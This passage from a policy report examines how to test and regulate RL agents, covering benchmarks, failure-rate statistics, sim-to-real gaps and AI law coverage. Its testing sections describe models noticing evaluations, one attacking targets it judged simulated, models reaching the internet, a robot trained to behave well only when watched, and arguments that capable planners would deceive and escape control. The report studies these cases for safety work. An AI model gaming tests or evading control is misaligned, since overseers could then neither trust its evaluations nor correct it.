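The lack of a transcript to search is a bigger problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, after four incidents in other hacking tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. A first scan looked for clues such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Engineers could similarly search a delivery robot's records for every time it came within 20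 centimetres of a person. But they would need a different search for each kind of harm, and some harms, such as an agent misleading its customers, are harder to search for than a web address.

### What game benchmarks measure

RL researchers have plenty of tests that don't need language, but these measure skill.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Plays classic video games, usually after training on each one | The training method works on many different tasks |
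| ProcGen | Plays levels that a program generates | The agent's skill carries over to new levels of a familiar game |
| Craftax | Finds food, makes tools and explores dungeons, in a mixture of Crafter and NetHack | The agent can explore and plan over a long game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Works out the rules and the aim of unfamiliar puzzle games | The agent can master a new task in few actions |

ARC-AGI-3 is the newest of these. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with a handful of possible actions and no instructions. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The score for each level is

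(human actions / agent's actions)²

so an agent that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. The baseline comes from members of the public who were new to the game, and later levels count for more than early ones.

Agent-first systems initially did better than LLMs on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but LLMs have since overtaken them. The best AI system in the benchmark's 2025 preview was StochasticGoose, an RL agent built on an image-processing network, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that leading AI models scored 0% on the first preview games, and that a program that systematically mapped each game's states also did much better than LLMs.

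| Date | System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preview | StochasticGoose | RL agent | 12.58% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | LLM | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, set-up that preserves its reasoning | LLM | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Frieder's competition entry | LLM agent on a single graphics card | 75.56% |

The preview used different games, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives both September results, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra did this by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and planning with them. In effect, an LLM built a small world model for each game as it played. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026)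 describes an entry that recorded confirmed and rejected rules in files and had no learned policy for exploring. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version of Astra had reached 100% by December.

Ineffable, Oak Lab and AMI have not published scores on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier systems built on reinforcement learning instead of LLMs, such as MuZero and Disco57, are still very strong on older benchmarks such as Atari. The three companies present the ability to learn an unfamiliar game quickly as a reason to move away from LLMs, but LLM agents can now do this, at least in turn-based puzzles.

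A high score on any of these benchmarks is weak evidence of safety, because the games contain nobody to hurt and losing does no harm. ARC-AGI-3 treats risk as one of the resources an agent should conserve, but it measures all of them by counting actions, on the grounds that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. A delivery robot that pushes past a patient would score better on that measure than one that waits.

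The scoring gives full credit for some kinds of cheating. The designers considered an agent that finds a two-action exploit in a level that takes a person 20 actions. They capped an agent's efficiency at 1.15 times the human baseline to stop one such level from distorting the average, so the exploit still scores slightly more on that level than matching the baseline would. Rewarding the exploit is reasonable in a test of skill, but a safety test would need to penalise it.

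A model's score also depends on the software around it. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% by itself and 100% as part of NVIDIA's agent system. A safety test of a network alone could underestimate the full product's abilities by as much. Testers of an agent-first system would therefore need its search procedure, sensors and safety filter as well as its weights.

Researchers could borrow the format for safety tests. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) used a similar format on a small scale, with simple games that had a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. Only the hidden score penalizes this. A modern version could be as varied as ARC-AGI-3 and would work for agents with or without language, though each company would still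 have to connect its agent to the games.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the hospital lets the delivery robot make 3,000 trips and it never hits anyone. If the true rate of collisions is p per trip and the trips are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, this is about 5%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, or a little lower when n is small. V-JEPA 2-AC reached the right position in all 20 of its trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

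A collision rate of 0.1% would be alarming in a hospital, because at 200 deliveries a day it means a collision every five days on average. To show with the same confidence that the robot hits somebody less than once in ten years, the hospital would need 30 years of deliveries without a collision, or one year with 30 robots.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose somebody with a walking frame is in the way on 1% of trips in the test ward, and the robot hits 5% of these people. Its overall collision rate is 0.05%, so it has about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision. If the hospital then moves the same robot to a ward where people with walking frames are in the way on 20% of trips, the rate rises to 1%, or two collisions a day. A tester who deliberately put people with walking frames in its path would have found the problem within a few dozen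 trips.

The limit stops applying when the agent changes, as a continual learner does. It also doesn't cover attackers, who search for weaknesses instead of choosing situations at random. KataGo, for example, played in public for years before anybody used the ring attack.

### From the simulator to the ward

A simulator can run three million deliveries without putting a patient at risk, which would lower the limit to one in a million, but only for the robot's behavior in the simulator.

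In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI measured how much worse a policy can perform on a real robot than in simulation. Researchers trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand to one requested orientation after another. Each trial ended when the policy failed or reached 50 orientations in a row. The median trial reached all 50 in simulation but 13 on the real hand, even though the researchers had varied friction, weights and other physical properties during training to prepare the policy for the difference. A policy trained without this variation had a median of 0 on the real hand.

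More simulated runs would not have revealed this gap. Even results from a real machine may not carry over to another one. Keen found that its Atari policies did worse on a second robot of the same design.

Testers can make simulated results more credible by running a few hundred trials both in simulation and on a real robot. If the simulator correctly predicts how often the robot scrapes a wall, they have some reason to believe its figures for collisions with people. But the comparison works only for failures common enough to occur in a few hundred real trials, and the accidents people worry about most are rare.

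### Recognising a test

A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. LLMs often recognise that they may be in a test. In a test by the British government's AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts. This figure doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. The change could be for the worse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was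 attacking were part of a simulation.

LLMs can learn about tests from their training text. An agent without language can't, but it doesn't need the concept of a test to behave differently in one. It only needs to detect a difference between the test and normal use, and to have a reason to respond to it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that recognised emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. People wrote that software deliberately, but training could produce a similar rule by accident.

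Suppose the delivery robot does 10% of its training in a laboratory with a grey floor and the rest on wards with blue floors. The robot earns 10 points for waiting for people, wherever it is. For continuing without waiting, it earns 12 points on the wards, where nobody checks, and 7 in the laboratory, where a supervisor subtracts 5.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always wait | 10.0 |
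| Always push on | 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.5 |
| Wait on grey floors, push on over blue ones | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 |

The third behaviour earns the most reward, so training reinforces it. The robot would pass every laboratory test without any awareness that it is deceiving anyone. Designers can prevent this by applying the same penalties everywhere or by excluding laboratory experience from training. The second option is difficult with an agent that keeps learning, because it also learns from every monthly retest.

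Deliberately behaving well to pass a test requires much more from an agent. It would have to predict how people would respond to a bad result, as it would to plan around an off switch, and a closed simulation gives it no data about that.

Testers can check whether an incidental clue makes a robot behave differently in the laboratory than on a hospital ward, without asking it anything. They could lay grey flooring on a ward and blue flooring in the laboratory, and see whether the robot's behaviour depends on the floor colour rather than the location. This is easier than the equivalent test for an LLM, where almost anything about the wording might reveal that it is a test. But the testers have to guess which clue matters, and in a real building it could be the lighting, the echo or the absence of children.

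### Can the most capable planners be tested at all?

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a paper in *Science*, argue that for sufficiently capable agents this problem has no solution. Their subject is long-term planning agents, which include RL agents with long horizons. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that plans far enough ahead to maximise a reward has a reason to deceive people and escape their control, if it gets the opportunity.
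2. To find out whether it would do so, testers have to give it an opportunity, either a real one or a fake one.
3. If the opportunity is real, the test is dangerous.
4. If it is fake, a capable enough agent may notice and behave well, so the test is uninformative.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* concludes that testing is unlikely to uncover the danger, and that developers should not be permitted to build such agents.

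The first step relies on the reward-tampering argument that Cohen made with Hutter and Osborne in 2022 and shares its weaknesses, such as assuming that the agent considers how its reward reaches it. Someone who rejects that argument can still accept the rest, because testers need to know whether an agent would escape control even if they think it probably wouldn't.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks for an agent trained in simulation, because its developers control everything it observes and it has never experienced a real world to compare with a fake one. They could add a fake exit to the simulation and see whether the agent uses it. The developers lose this advantage once the agent gets real sensors. OpenAI's robot hand shows how much a simulation can differ from reality, and a capable agent could detect the difference. The fake exit would reveal nothing if the agent had a reason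 to wait for the real world before misbehaving.

Experience with LLMs also counts against the fourth step, at least for current systems. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and attacked them anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the test in simulation, where nobody could get hurt. They advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even if the model concludes that it is in a simulation. But the original test supports the third step, since it revealed the behaviour by letting the model affect real people. Anthropic's four incidents happened in supposedly safe tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them.

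Another objection is that engineers can use evidence other than behavioural tests. If they know that an agent plans only three steps ahead and can only set the speed of a pump, they don't need to test whether it would escape if given the chance. Probes might also reveal a plan that the agent never carries out. But these alternatives work best for limited agents, and Cohen and colleagues are concerned with agents that have long horizons and wide powers.

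Developers could also test a series of gradually stronger agents, in the hope that an early one tries to escape and fails. But a clean result for one agent doesn't guarantee the same for a stronger one, and nobody can say in advance when an agent will be capable enough to recognize that it is being tested. The *Science* argument is therefore convincing for an extremely capable planner, but it doesn't show how close Ineffable's superlearner would have to come to that level before testing stopped working. Ordinary testing is still informative for a warehouse robot or a cooling controller.

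### What outsiders can examine

Outside evaluation is limited even for LLMs. The research organisation METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that the company could redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

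No outside organisation appears to have published a safety evaluation of a system from the agent-first companies Ineffable, Oak Lab, Keen or AMI. Most of these companies have nothing to test yet, and their secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to prepare suitable tests.

Outsiders can examine earlier systems instead. Researchers found the ring attack because KataGo is free to download. Leela Chess Zero and Disco103 are also public. AMI has promised to release open-source software, which would allow similar research on its systems if the release includes the trained world model and the guardrails. Ineffable has made no comparable promise. Its agent would also be harder to study from the weights alone, because testers would need the simulated world it learned in to find out what its observations and actions mean.

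## Which laws and company safety policies apply

The law partly determines whether outsiders ever examine these agents. Legislators wrote most current rules for advanced AI with LLMs in mind. A hypothetical company can illustrate which agents those rules cover. It trains an agent entirely by self-play in a simulated world, using no text and 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). The company has no revenue, and its agent outputs only actions, such as the settings of a machine.

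### The EU's test for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to do many distinct tasks. Because this definition is hard to apply, the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. According to its *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper set the threshold at 10²².

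The hypothetical company exceeds the compute threshold a hundredfold but fails the output test, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to it, though that isn't certain. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a model can count as general-purpose below the threshold, or not count above it, depending on its generality, which the guidelines don't define. A weather model, for example, is unlikely to count. An agent that runs one kind of machine seems similarly specialized, but Ineffable's superlearner, if it worked as investors describe, would be more general than any LLM. The output test is also harder to apply if the agent can press keys, because it could then type sentences.

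Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may count as presenting systemic risk, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. Their providers must assess and reduce risks that the European Commission says include loss of control over the model. Loss of control is at least as serious a risk for a capable planner as for a chatbot, but the duty applies only if the planner counts as a general-purpose model.

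The Act also exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that only experiments on an agent in simulation therefore has no duties under the Act, however capable the agent becomes.

### High-risk uses

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, not on whether it learned from text. They cover the safety components of certain products, such as medical devices, and a list of uses that includes hiring, policing and the safe supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If the hypothetical agent controlled a city's heating network and its failure could endanger people, it would probably be high-risk, while an agent that plays StarCraft would not.

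The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works, log events automatically, make sure people can oversee and stop it, and show that it is accurate and robust. Some of these duties would be awkward for agent-first companies. Oak Lab's methods don't store the agent's experience, so the company would have to add a log. The Act also requires representative training data, which makes sense for a collection of X-rays but is hard to apply to games an agent plays against itself.

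The Act allows for continual learning. Before sale, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. If the system keeps learning afterwards, changes that the provider specified in that assessment don't require a new one. The maker of the hospital delivery robot could specify that it will adapt to worn wheels, but no one could list in advance the subtasks that an OaK agent will invent. If a new subtask affected safety, the robot might have to be assessed again.

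The Act set August 2026 as the start date for duties on the listed uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties to as late as December 2027.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A foundation model must be "trained on a broad set of data", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The hypothetical company used a tenth of the threshold computing power, so the law doesn't cover it, whatever its model's data or output.

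New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with almost the same definition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original version covered developers whose computing costs exceeded $100 million overall and $5 million for at least one frontier model. The amended version reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, as California does. It also excludes distilled models, small models trained to mimic larger ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The change from spending to revenue favours well-funded start-ups, because a company with Ineffable's $1.1 billion could spend far more than $100 million on computing before it had any revenue.

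A company with no revenue can still have legal obligations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), every frontier developer must produce a transparency report, but only large ones must also publish safety protocols.

If the hypothetical company's next agent uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the question is whether its training data are "broad". The company's lawyers could argue that a billion games of one kind are narrow, and that a "set of data" means something people collected beforehand. A regulator could reply that a simulated world with chemistry, trade and language supplies experience as varied as the internet. Ineffable would find it hard to tell regulators that its agent's training was narrow while telling investors that the agent will learn everything. V-JEPA 2's million hours of internet video are plainly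 broad, but AMI could argue that a model that predicts embeddings is not "designed for generality of output".

In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature found that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. This finding is about foundation models, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent trained on narrow data. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which gives the state a regular chance to cover such agents. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

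### The bills before Congress

Three federal bills on frontier AI were pending in early December 2026. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the three-part definition of a foundation model and sets the threshold at "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260, though the drafters presumably meant 10²⁶. Coverage therefore depends on compute and the type of system, not on what the system can do.

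The bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits agents much better than its definition of a model does. It includes a system evading its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or theft if a person did it. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If sixty hospital robots each badly injured one patient, that would probably count as sixty incidents, so the definition wouldn't cover them.

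An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A blogger called this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, because a rich laboratory with no sales would have had no duties. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, the same blogger says the FRONTIER Act fixes this, since its basic transparency and incident-reporting duties apply at any revenue. But the fix is only partial, because only "large" developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, and a developer counts as large only if it has both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Ineffable could therefore spend everything it has raised without counting as large.

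The July bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made a dangerous agent possible with 10²⁴ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two competing proposals. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

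Testing models before internal use would be especially relevant to Ineffable, which could run a powerful agent for years before selling one. The liability rule would suit a case in which a robot runs into a patient. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as covering "frontier" AI, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as covering "advanced" models. It is unclear from either word whether the hypothetical company is covered. If the final bills borrow California's definition, neither will cover the company. The same applies to the White House's SI Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

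Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a simpler, earlier proposal that covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its data or output. The table compares these approaches for the hypothetical company and its bigger successor.

| Rule | Agent trained with 10²⁵ operations | Agent trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
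| EU duties for general-purpose models | Probably outside | Probably outside, unless it is very general |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Apply if its use is high-risk | Apply if its use is high-risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Outside | Basic duties, if its data are broad and its output general |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Outside | Basic duties, if its data are broad and its output general |
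| Compute-only bill | Outside | Covered |

### Counting the operations

Even the compute-only rule is less clear for self-play than for an LLM, because it's uncertain whether generating games counts as training. Most of AlphaZero's chips generated games, and only about 1.3% of the chips trained its network. If an agent's developers divided 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same way, training the network would account for about 2.5 × 10²⁴, far below the American threshold. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as training compute, which would presumably include self-play. The July FRONTIER text counts reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the compute used to generate the agent's experience. Regulators should add a sentence clarifying whether this compute counts, because otherwise companies have a reason to choose the lower figure.

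Neither method would cover Oak Lab's planned agent. Current data-centre chips perform very roughly 2 trillion operations per joule. At 20 watts, that is 4 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the agent would need about 80,000 years to reach 10²⁶. If chips became 100 times more efficient, it would still need 800 years. With those more efficient chips, it would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ within ten months, but it would have spent that time learning in somebody's home or workplace.

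### What the companies have promised

Where the law doesn't apply, the public has to rely on the companies' own commitments. A useful commitment would resemble the safety framework in the FRONTIER Act. That framework has to explain what level of risk the company would accept, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, who checks those decisions, and how it responds to incidents.

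The public statements of the agent-first companies and their backers are much vaguer. Index Ventures reports that it "pushed hard on governance" before investing in Ineffable and was satisfied with Silver's answers, but doesn't say what they were. It also quotes Silver's hope that the company will represent "the best of humanity, for humanity", which nobody could check. Company records do show who has been in charge. Kahn reports that Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur who set up the company on Silver's behalf, gave up significant control in February 2026 and left the board in July.

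AMI's website promises "controllable and safe" systems and open publication. Outsiders can more easily hold the company to the second promise, because they will be able to see whether the papers and software appear. Oak Lab's founders want an agent that keeps its own knowledge coherent, and Keen has described the reflex that protects its joystick motors. These engineering aims and measures don't commit either company to test an agent for dangerous behaviour or to hold back one that fails.

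The British government has a more direct way to influence Ineffable than the other governments, because its Sovereign AI programme is an investor. Investors usually put their conditions in private agreements, but the government could make access to its supercomputers depend on testing by its AI Security Institute, and publish that condition. The condition would apply years before Ineffable had revenue or a product, though the government would lose its leverage if the company could easily buy computing power elsewhere.

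### Regulating what an agent can do

A law could instead apply to any system with dangerous abilities, however it was built. This would cover an agent that can design poisons even if it was trained with only 10²² operations, and would leave out a harmless one trained with 10²⁷. It would also avoid arguments about whether self-play counts as broad data.

The United States has already tried something similar. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* examines several legal definitions, including two in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One covered models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until officials could set technical conditions for this, the reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.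 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order used compute because companies can calculate it before training begins. They can measure an agent's abilities only afterwards, when a dangerous agent may already exist. Most existing tests also don't suit an agent without language. An agent that keeps learning could be legal when a customer buys it and exceed the legal limit a month later without anyone noticing. A rule based on abilities therefore gives companies much less certainty, and those that avoid looking for dangerous abilities could benefit from it.

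As a compromise, legislators could keep counting operations but set a lower limit, like the one for biological models, for agents that are trained to act over long periods or have access to laboratories, payments or power stations. Inspectors can check access fairly easily, since they can see what an agent is connected to without understanding its neural network.

### Regulating how far ahead it plans

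Cohen, Kolt and colleagues' proposal to ban sufficiently capable long-term planners, on the grounds that nobody can test them safely, would make the planning horizon a legal matter. The horizon is relevant because an agent that plans only a few minutes ahead has little reason to build up resources or prevent a shutdown next week. In some designs, inspectors could even read it from the code. For an agent trained on discounted rewards, a common measure is

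effective horizon = 1 / (1 − γ) steps

With ten-minute steps, the heating controller's effective horizon is 100 minutes (ten steps) at γ = 0.9 and almost 17 hours (100 steps) at γ = 0.99.

A limit on the number of steps would be easy to evade, because 100 steps of a month each cover more than eight years. The law would have to use clock time, and even then the limit would be wrong for many agents. An agent that schedules repairs to a heating network may need to plan a year ahead, while one that breaks into computer networks could do serious damage within an hour.

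The planning horizon set in the code can also be misleading, because a learned value function can account for goals beyond it and some networks look ahead even without search. Inspectors could instead measure the horizon from behaviour, by letting the agent choose between a small reward now and a larger one later, but an agent that takes the smaller one may not have learned that the larger one was coming.

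A planning horizon might work better as the basis for an exemption than for a ban. A company would face lighter rules if it could show that its training never rewards an agent for effects beyond a certain time, as MONA does by limiting each reward to the current step. Inspectors would have to check that the overseer's approval, or any learned value function, didn't reintroduce longer-term goals. They would need access to the training code as well as the finished agent, and AMI's promise of open-source software might make that easier. Ineffable would gain little from this exemption, because it wants its agent to discover strategies whose value people can't judge in advance.
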